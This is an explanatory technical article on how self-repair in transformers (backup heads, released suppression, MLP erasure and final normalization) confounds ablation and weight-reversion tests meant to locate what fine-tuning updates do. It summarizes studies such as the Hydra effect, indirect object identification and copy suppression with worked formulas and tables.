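# Self-repair and compensation as confounds in ablation tests of localized weight updates

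## Fine-tuning updates and the tests used to locate what they do

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been through a long, general training run called pretraining. It is shorter and narrower than pretraining, and may teach a language model to solve mathematics problems or follow instructions, for example. It works by changing the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. To find out which changes produce the new skill, researchers often undo some of them and measure how much of the skill is lost. But the rest of the network keeps computing after the edit and can make up for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair or compensation. A small loss may therefore mean either that the undone changes did little, or that they did a good deal and other parts of the network compensated.

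### How a transformer turns text into scores

Most of these networks are transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, has several heads that run in parallel and move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head's query and key weights set how much each earlier position affects the result, and its value and output weights set what the head copies across. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that processes each position separately.

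Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it, so that the vector at any depth is a running sum of everything before it. This running sum is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it as follows for the seven-billion-weight language model that they studied at Google DeepMind:

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its MLP. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$:

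$$\text{logits} = \text{RMSNorm}(z^{L})\,W_U$$

RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The model then produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a final softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

Because component outputs are summed in the residual stream, each one affects the logits both directly and through every later head and MLP, which take it as part of their input. The normalization divisor also depends on the whole sum. An edit to an early layer can therefore change the output of any later component.

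### What fine-tuning changes

The fine-tuning update of a weight, also called its delta, is the fine-tuned value minus the pretrained one. For all the weights together,

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{0}$$

where $\theta_{0}$ stands for the pretrained weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned weights. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, distinguish two ways of testing a chosen part of the delta. Reversion sets the chosen weights back to their pretrained values and keeps all the other updates. Retention does the opposite: it keeps only the chosen updates and sets everything else back.

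There are practical reasons to hope that a small part of the delta carries the skill. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) point out that a developer who adapts one model for many tasks or users could then store a few thousand numbers per task instead of a whole new model. Knowing where skills sit might also help stop new training from damaging old abilities, they add. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores a block of neighbouring layers to their pretrained weights to bring back the variety that a model's answers lose in later training. The method accepts only blocks whose restoration keeps answer quality above a set threshold, so it works only if the skill survives without those layers' updates.

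Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward signal scores them, seemed to offer an unusually good case. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after this training, across seven algorithms and ten models. Reinforcement learning had changed 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, had changed 85% to 94%. In training with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, about 20% of the weights received consistent updates, another 8% received updates that cancelled out over the run, and about 70% appeared untouched.

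The changed 20% of weights account for the entire difference between the two models, since restoring all of them gives back the pretrained model. But that percentage does not show how the skill is divided among them. Even 5% of a seven-billion-weight model is 350 million weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found similarly sparse updates in nearly every matrix of every layer, except for the weights of the normalization layers. The update matrices also had, on average, more than 99% of the highest possible rank, so the changes were not confined to a few directions. The fine-tuned model is not itself sparse, because the unchanged weights still take part in every computation, and the changed weights have their effect through them.

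A weight counted as untouched may still have received updates too small to change its stored value. The models in this comparison store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with coarse steps. According to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, rounding erases a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.50 therefore has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. At the learning rate they used, a typical training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so reaching that threshold would take some 650 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which these small steps add up, and at any given step about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient, the value used to determine which way to move them. Hu, Zhao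 and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both copies of a 30-billion-weight model during reinforcement learning and found that on average a step changed more than 99% of the 32-bit weights and about 0.6% of their bfloat16 counterparts.

The size of the "subnetwork" depends a good deal on how one counts changed weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the changed share of one of their models rises from 4% to 28%, while in another it stays between 31% and 32%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, consider any fixed tolerance unreliable, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with the size of the numbers. By their own test, which allows for this, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after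 supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still changed fewer weights, but the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got models that performed identically but had no sparsity.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. When they ran reinforcement learning five times from the same starting model on different data, the sets of weights that changed overlapped more than chance would produce, and Mukherjee and colleagues had seen the same across random seeds. Something about the pretrained model therefore affects which weights visibly change. But the skill may not need those particular weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) let reinforcement learning change only a random 1% of a small language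 model's weights, and repeated this with 20 random selections that barely overlapped. Nearly all of the runs matched or beat full fine-tuning. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and the restricted runs needed much higher learning rates and collapsed more often. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the task depends on one particular set of weights.

How far a weight moved is also a poor guide to what an update does. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares a mathematics model with a related general-purpose model and identifies the 1% of channels (individual coordinates inside a layer) whose activity differs most between them. Only 3.8% to 5.6% of these were also among the 1% whose weights differed most. Chance alone would give 1%, so the two measures are related, but only weakly. One has to intervene on an update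 to learn what it does.

### Four operations that are easily confused

Researchers intervene in several ways and sometimes call all of them "ablation." Suppose fine-tuning changes a single weight from its pretrained value of 0.50 to 0.53, an update of 0.03. The weight multiplies an input of 2.00, and for now we treat it as a whole component.

| Operation | Weight afterwards | Output for an input of 2.00 |
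|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Reverting the weight | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Subtracting the update | 0.53 − 0.03 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Setting the weight to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Ablating the output (with zero) | 0.53 | 0 |

Reverting a weight and subtracting its update are the same edit, apart from rounding. The results differ only when someone subtracts something other than the full update. For example, subtracting the update twice gives 0.47, which is not the weight's value in either model.

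Setting the weight to zero is far more drastic. It removes the full 0.53, of which 0.50 was there before fine-tuning, along with whatever the pretrained network used that 0.50 for. When Panigrahi and colleagues kept the fine-tuned values in a chosen region and set all other weights to zero instead of to their pretrained values, the model showed none of the skill, even with 90% of the weights kept. Such a collapse is evidence about pretraining at least as much as about the fine-tuning update.

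Some edits that appear to remove only a fine-tuning update also remove pretrained function. Liao and colleagues describe one such edit in their experiments on an image model. They find a direction that stands out in the update to an attention head, then delete everything the head's output weights produce along that direction. In the model they trained to recognize financial charts, the head's total weight along such directions was on average about 28 times as large as the part due to fine-tuning, so most of what the edit deleted came from pretraining.

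Ablating an activation leaves the weights unchanged and replaces a component's output while the model is running, with zeros, the component's average output or its output on some other input. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output at the last token position with what the same layer had produced on 15 other prompts. In the one-weight example, ablating with zero and zeroing the weight give the same output, but a real component contains many weights, and zeroing one of them leaves the others active. Ablation removes everything the component contributes, from both pretraining and fine-tuning, including any information it was only passing along. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) object to ablation and to activation patching, which copies in activations from another run, because overwriting an activation also overwrites the information that earlier layers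 put into it. They argue that the experimenter therefore cannot tell a component that retrieves a fact from one that relays it. A head reverted to its pretrained weights, in contrast, keeps running, but on a residual stream that the remaining updates have altered. This combination occurred in neither the pretrained nor the fine-tuned model.

The operations also differ in reach. An experimenter can ablate one head at one token position in one prompt, but a weight edit applies at every position in every prompt, because the model uses the same matrices for every token. Reverting the value weights of an early layer, for example, changes what that layer adds even in prompts unrelated to the skill, and later attention heads carry the altered results from position to position. Nief and colleagues designed their method to avoid this by switching between pretrained and fine-tuned weights from one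 token position to the next.

### From a small drop to "these weights do not matter"

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a study of how training on new facts disturbs a transformer's memory of old ones, includes a typical reversion test. The training had produced a shared shift in the model's final internal vectors for the old facts. To find its source, the experimenters restored one group of weights at a time to its earlier values, without retraining, and measured how much of the shift disappeared. Restoring the attention value and output weights removed 84% of it, the query and key weights 11%, and the input embedding 2%. The paper notes that these shares need not add up to 100%, because each comes from a separate edit with all other weights left at their fine-tuned values. The 11% is therefore the effect of reverting the query and key weights in that setting, not a fixed share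 of the shift that can be attributed to them.

When the same procedure is applied to a skill instead of a shift, a small drop in performance is evidence that the reverted weights do not carry the skill only if everything outside them contributes just what it did before. This premise usually goes unstated, and it is doubtful in a transformer because every later component computes its output from the altered stream. McGrath and colleagues showed that later layers can offset part of an ablation in this way. Liao and colleagues make the corresponding point about weWeights updates. The remaining updates may support the same predictions, so a small drop does not show how much of the improvement the removed updates could supply by themselves. In their retention experiments, those updates alone sometimes supplied most of the improvement.

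This kind of compensation happens within one forward pass, a single run of the model from input to output, and no weights change after the edit. Networks also recover more slowly through further training, which is easy to confuse with compensation because both restore performance. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought back behaviour that a weight edit had removed while reversing less than 1% of the edit. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) describes resetting every type of weight but one to its starting values, then training the network again to see which type gave the new training a head start. The random subsets of Adewuyi and colleagues belong with these cases because they show which weights could learn a skill when training has no others to use, but not which weights carry it in a model that has already learned it. A reversion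 test involves no training after the edit, so relearning cannot affect its result, but compensation within the forward pass can.

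## Measuring how much later layers compensate for an ablation

To measure compensation, one needs to know how much an ablation would have lowered the model's final score if the rest of the network had stayed the same. Component outputs add up in the residual stream, so one can calculate how much a component contributes to the score and compare that with how much the score drops when the component is ablated. If the drop is smaller than the contribution, later parts of the network have made up the difference.

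### Direct effect and total effect

Researchers call this contribution the component's direct effect. For a component with output $a$, and for one possible next token $i$, it is

$$\text{DE}(a) = \left[\frac{a}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U\right]_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the divisor in the final RMSNorm, $G$ contains its learned factors, and $W_U$ is again the unembedding. The calculation keeps $\sigma$ at its value from the unedited run, so the direct effects of all components and the initial token vector add up to the logit.

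An ablation replaces $a$ with some other output $\tilde{a}$. If every other component went on producing exactly what it produced before, the logit would change by

$$\Delta\text{DE} = \text{DE}(\tilde{a}) - \text{DE}(a)$$

The other components do not stand still, however. Let $M(a)$ be everything they output when the chosen component outputs $a$, and let $y$ be the resulting logit. The total effect of the ablation is the change that actually occurs:

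$$\text{TE} = y\big(\tilde{a},\,M(\tilde{a})\big) - y\big(a,\,M(a)\big)$$

Both quantities are negative when the ablated component was helping, so what matters is the size of the loss.

The total loss should be at least as large as the direct loss. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a later MLP reads that layer's output and adds 1 more because of it. Ablating the attention layer should then lower the logit by 3, of which 2 is the direct loss. If the MLP didn't use the layer's output, the total loss would be 2. It can fall below 2 only if something later raises the logit in response to the ablation.

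McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and most prompts, ablating a layer changed the output less than the layer's direct contribution would suggest. The two measures also correlated poorly, except near the end of the network. Removing a layer that appears to contribute a lot may therefore do little damage, and a ranking of layers by ablation damage can differ considerably from a ranking by contribution.

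### Whole layers in a Chinchilla model

The study dates from July 2023 and gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. It used a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. The metric was the logit of the model's top-ranked next token.

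For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues first ran the unmodified model and recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP. They then ablated one layer at a time and recorded all the direct effects again. Averaged over the 15 replacement outputs, the ablated layer's direct effect dropped to about zero, as intended. Results varied widely between individual replacements, so one or two would not have been enough.

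Comparing the two sets of readings shows which layers changed. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's score now lowered it by less. Both changes leave the score higher than one would expect from the ablation alone, and both count as compensation here, but only the increased contribution from a later attention layer is strictly the Hydra effect.

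To put a number on the whole response, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. For an ablation of attention layer $k$ in a network of $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^{l}) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^{l})$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the attention and MLP outputs, as before. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in the same layer comes after the attention heads and can already respond to their loss.

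They then fitted a straight line at each layer, with one point per prompt, to predict the compensation from the ablated layer's direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. The more a layer had contributed on a given prompt, the more the later layers restored, but the 92% is not the share of the damage they repaired. That share depends on the slope of the line, which was below one at every layer past layer 13. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the later layers restored roughly 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 3 logits would lower the score by about 0.9.

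The repair was therefore only partial, and ablating these layers still did some harm. But an experimenter who looked only at the output would have estimated the layers' contribution at less than a third of its actual size.

The relationship did not hold in the earliest and last layers. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so the formula had little to compare the loss with. In the last few layers, the direct effect was nearly equal to the total effect because few layers follow that could respond.

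The Chinchilla model compensated for ablations even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Researchers who had earlier seen attention heads take over from ablated ones in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, had suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout may still encourage compensation, but it is not necessary for it.

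### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text language models process, and removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated individual heads, using text from The Pile, the large general collection on which the Pythia family of open models was trained. Their main run covered every head of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on one million tokens. They replaced each ablated head's output with one from an unrelated passage and scored the token that actually came next in the text, even when the model ranked another token higher.

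They define self-repair as the gap between what happened to the logit and what the head's own change would have done to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the total effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Replacing the head's output with one from an unrelated passage brings its direct effect near zero, a change of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table compares this case with four others with invented numbers.

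| Case | Head's direct effect | Its change after ablation | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Partial repair | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| Downstream breakage | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Repair of a harmful head's loss | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

A negative value can mean two different things, as the last two rows show. Some heads lower the score of the correct token, so removing one should raise the score. If the rest of the network offsets that rise, the value is negative even though the network is compensating. But if removing a helpful head gives a negative value, the score has fallen by more than the head itself was contributing. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components that depended on the head perform worse without it. One would ordinarily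 expect this outcome in every case, and they did not study it further.

The formula also gives only a net figure. If one later component restores 0.3 logits and another loses 0.3 because it lacks its usual input, the result is zero, the same as if neither had changed.

Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. By this measure, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models from several families with up to seven billion parameters. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed it. That model runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization can respond to the ablation of a last-layer head.

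When Rushing and Nanda presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, they described self-repair as "imperfect" and "noisy". The imperfection agrees with the Chinchilla result, but the noise is a newer finding, and averages conceal most of it. They plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Later layers compensated for ablating two of the heads on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. It ranged from negligible to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model predicted the correct token better without the head. The other two heads showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the loss, even though one of them had substantial direct effects. The relation was equally loose in the Chinchilla data. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that this was because ablating a whole layer is a drastic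 edit, and that single heads would behave more regularly, but the heads they tested did not.

This makes percentages unreliable. On a token where a head contributes 0.01 logits, an incidental shift of 0.2 elsewhere counts as 2,000% repair, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda expressed repair as a share of the direct effect, they kept only the top 2% of tokens and capped each value between 0 and 100%, and they warn that both choices change the answer considerably. They think the data rule out any simple rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%". The Chinchilla figure likewise describes one model on one kind of prompt, so I would not use it to scale up the result of another ablation.

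### Larger models, other architectures and damaged weights

Later work has tested compensation more widely, and the most striking result concerns model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Each prompt describes two people, for example Mary and John going to a store and John giving a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name from earlier in the sentence, and adjusted the number of heads so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. Before ablation, every model scored between about 4 and 5.

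| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Change in score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcorrected, so these heads would have looked useless or slightly harmful in an output-only test. The two largest restored about a third of the deficit. The contrast was similar with a smaller deficit of 0.5 logits, where the 410M model restored about 0.55 and the 12B model about 0.12.

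This evidence is too limited to show that ablations become trustworthy in large models. It comes from sentences built on 30 templates and from one trained model at each size, although a second family, OPT, showed the same trend. The seven-billion-weight Chinchilla model restored roughly 70%, more than twice the share for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the tasks, the scores and the units removed all differed, but they suggest that size alone will not predict how much a network compensates.

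In the same study, Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them. They rounded the weights of ten such heads in the 410M model to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately crude scheme. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54. With a better rounding scheme, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose unevenly from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B. Rounding is more like a reversion test than ablation is, since it also changes a component's weights but leaves the component working.

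The pattern extends beyond one well-studied circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that become important only after other heads are ablated. In eight models from six architecture families, the heads they picked explained the behaviour better than random sets of the same size.

Outside language models the evidence is more indirect. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that alternate attention with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence while keeping a running summary. Replacing one block's output with its average lowered accuracy by a mean of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of those single losses. To check whether any large disturbance would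 do the same, they added disturbances of equal size with the channels shuffled, and these compounded far less. Blocks of one type evidently contribute something together that single ablations do not show.

After an ablation, later blocks may respond to the loss, or several blocks may have held the same information all along. Output accuracy alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tried to separate them in six tabular foundation models, which use the labelled rows of a table to predict labels for the unlabelled rows without further training. They trained a separate decoder to make predictions from each layer, then skipped one layer and tracked prediction quality through the rest of the network. If the skipped layer was merely redundant, quality should change little at any depth. If later layers repair the damage, quality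 should drop just after the gap and then recover.

When Balef and colleagues skipped a middle or later layer, performance dropped and then recovered over the following layers, most clearly in the second version of TabPFN. In most of the models, skipping the first layer caused a loss from which the later layers never recovered. TabICL and LimiX-2M were less affected, and both process the table more heavily before it reaches the main stack of layers. Balef and colleagues infer that the early layers of the other models mainly convert raw input into a form that the rest of the network can use, and that later layers cannot take over this job. Part of a drop may occur because a decoder receives states that were absent from its training. Even so, the difference between early and later layers is large, which is evidence against assuming that transformers compensate equally well for the loss of any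 layer.

### Functions that direct effects do not capture

The tabular study tracked predictions from layer to layer, whereas the language-model figures above rest on direct effects. A direct effect measures only what a component writes towards the score of a particular token, so it misses much of what a network does. For example, a head at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token score at the end of the prompt, because its output can get there only through a later attention head. Similarly, an early MLP may compute what a word refers to, which later layers then turn into an answer.

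The self-repair formula can be badly wrong for components like these. Suppose an early head supplies information that later heads convert into 5 logits for the right answer, while its own direct effect is zero. When we ablate the early head, another head supplies part of the same information, so the score falls by 2 logits instead of 5. The network has restored 3 logits, but the formula gives −2 − 0 = −2, which looks like downstream breakage.

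Rushing and Nanda regard their focus on direct effects as a strong limitation, and leave open whether other functions are repaired in the same way. McGrath and colleagues found that the attention layer that compensates for an ablation restores part of the score, but they do not know whether it also replaces the information that the ablated layer had been passing to other components. They think answering this would require experiments with several ablations at once.

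Direct effects also become less informative the further a component is from the output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven open model families, though not in GPT-2 or Phi, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, even without an ablation. A layer's output can therefore be rather different from what remains of it at the end of the model. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, this weakness of the measure explains why the compensating components identified so far are all in late layers. Compensation may well be common in earlier layers, but few of these studies could have detected it there. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes weights in nearly every layer, so many of the updates one might want to revert are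 in components whose direct effects capture little of what they do.

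## How backup heads, released suppression and normalization compensate

After an ablation, a model can recover the lost score in several ways. Another attention head may take over the ablated component's job. A component that had been lowering the answer's score may lower it less. Or the final normalization may scale up what is left in the residual stream, even if every other component behaves as before. The effect of normalization follows from the model's formula, but most of what researchers know about backup heads comes from one small model and one task.

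### Backup heads

The task, on which Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models, is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It is called indirect object identification because "Mary" is the sentence's indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, performs it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the average margin was 3.56 logits.

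A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that roughly follows this rule. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, other heads copy this record into the residual stream. There it enters the queries of later heads and steers them away from "John". Three of those later heads, the name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two more, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

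When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, even though these heads contribute most to the right answer. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated.

They measured direct effects again after this ablation and found that other heads now supplied the correct name. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight had attended and copied much like name movers, only more weakly. Two had copied both names equally, and the last two had attended mainly to "John". The label is loose, since it covers any head outside the other classes whose contribution after the ablation passed a 2% threshold. Two of the eight are in layer 9, the same layer as the earliest name movers.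 Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the ablation cannot change the outputs of these two, and at most six of the eight can be backups in the strict sense.

Gong and colleagues later measured this compensation. On their prompts, the intact model's margin was 2.57 logits, of which the eight backup heads directly contributed 0.57. Removing the three name movers raised the backups' contribution to 1.68 and lowered the margin only to 2.29. The backups' increase of 1.11 logits was about four times the 0.28 drop in the margin. Their contribution also grew with each name mover removed.

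To check that this rise sustained the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, probably because components after the backups respond to the freezing. Ablating the name movers and the backups together caused 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone.

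These compensating mechanisms are hard to detect in the intact model. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers matched the full model's margin to within 0.1 logits. Someone who checks only whether a circuit can do the task would therefore have no reason to include the backups.

The evidence suggests that ablating the name movers activates backup heads by changing their queries. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) combined the output weights of each name mover with the query and key weights of each later head to test, for 141 common names, whether copying a name makes the later head attend to it more or less. They found that backup heads attend less to a name that a name mover has already copied. Ablating the name movers removes this effect, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

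The signal that inhibits the backup heads is still unidentified. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", since its presence indicates that the answer is already in place. When they removed just this part from what the later heads received, most backup heads hardly responded, so these heads must be reacting to something else in the name movers' output.

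### Released suppression

In the intact model, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" because the name movers have predicted her name, and these negative heads lower its score. When the same ablation removes the name movers, these heads attend to "Mary" less and so lower its score less. McDougall and colleagues found that this release of suppression accounts for 39% of the net change in the later heads' contributions to the margin.

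McDougall and colleagues studied one of these heads, L10H7 (the eighth head in the eleventh layer, since numbering starts at zero), on ordinary web text and found that it does much the same job everywhere. For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already appeared, here "love". The head's query picks up this prediction and matches it to the earlier "love". The head then lowers the score of that word, which raises the correct continuation, "war", by comparison. They call this copy suppression.

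The head's weights fit this description. When the query is the direction that raises a token's logit, the head attends most strongly to that same token for about 96% of the vocabulary. For about 85% of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. Ablating everything in the head except these two operations preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

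Copy suppression compensates for an ablation by weakening, without any component taking over the lost function. Once the name movers are ablated, the model no longer strongly predicts "Mary", so the negative heads have little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing only the input the negative heads receive from the name movers. The two negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John".

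Suppression heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 normally reduces an overconfident prediction before L11H10, the second negative head, reads the residual stream. If we ablate L10H7, the prediction reaches L11H10 at full strength, and L11H10 suppresses it more. The ablation therefore understates L10H7's importance, as it does for helpful heads.

MLPs can cancel earlier outputs in a similar way, which is called erasure. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. Suppose an attention head adds $x$ to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. Together they contribute

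$$x - 0.7x = 0.3x$$

If we ablate the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so both contributions become zero. The logit falls by $0.3x$, although the head's direct effect was $x$. The difference of $0.7x$ counts as self-repair. It is called anti-erasure because it arises when the neuron stops cancelling the head's output.

This happens only if the neuron is responding to the head. If some earlier component caused both the head's contribution and the neuron's, the neuron would still subtract $0.7x$ after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full $x$.

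Anti-erasure and backup can both leave the output unchanged when a component is removed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network whose output is $x$ plus whatever a second component adds. In anti-erasure, the second component always adds $-x$, so the output is zero both before and after $x$ is removed. In backup, it adds nothing while $x$ is present and supplies the missing amount once $x$ is gone, so the output stays at its full value. Before removal, $x$ had no net effect on the output in the first case but supplied all of it in the second.

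In the Chinchilla model, the balance between backup attention and released suppression depends on depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers earlier in the network, later attention layers accounted for much of the response. By layer 22, changes in the MLPs predicted the total compensation better than changes in attention did, and at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from MLPs that erased less. The close relation between contribution and compensation at layer 23 therefore results mostly from released suppression, although the study is best known for heads that take over from others.

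Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons that compensate for an ablated head. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each of these tokens, they identified the neuron that did the most to restore the correct token's score. Most of these neurons had been lowering that score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole usually raised the score, so its total contribution would not have shown that some of its neurons were lowering it.

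A few neurons often do much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The top few neurons together frequently accounted for nearly all of the layer's repair.

By their estimate, about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly change, while the other 40% shift by small amounts that largely cancel. The top neurons' contributions can add up to the layer's total partly because these remaining changes offset one another. Not every neuron that responded strongly was an eraser. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron had a negative contribution on average before the ablation.

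The neurons involved also differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most for each token in the Pythia-160M experiment, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. Disabling a few erasing neurons found on one set of prompts therefore may not stop the compensation on another.

Backup and suppression may be less distinct than these descriptions suggest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the heads that respond to an ablation in the name task already offset a fixed proportion of the name movers' effect before the ablation.

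### Normalization

The final normalization can restore part of a lost score even if no later head or neuron changes its output. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, so if an ablation shortens the stream, the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions are scaled up.

To isolate the effect, take a head whose output goes only to the final stream, such as a last-layer head in a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel. Let $r$ be the final stream and $u$ the vector that converts it into the correct token's logit. Let $S$ be the divisor in the unedited run, written $\sigma$ in the earlier formula for the direct effect. The original logit is

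$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot u}{S}$$

The ablation changes the stream by $\Delta h$, which is the head's replacement output minus its original output, and the divisor becomes $S'$. The new logit is therefore

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta h \cdot u / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives

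$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term rescales the existing score, and the second rescales the loss. The first term matters more because the whole logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it.

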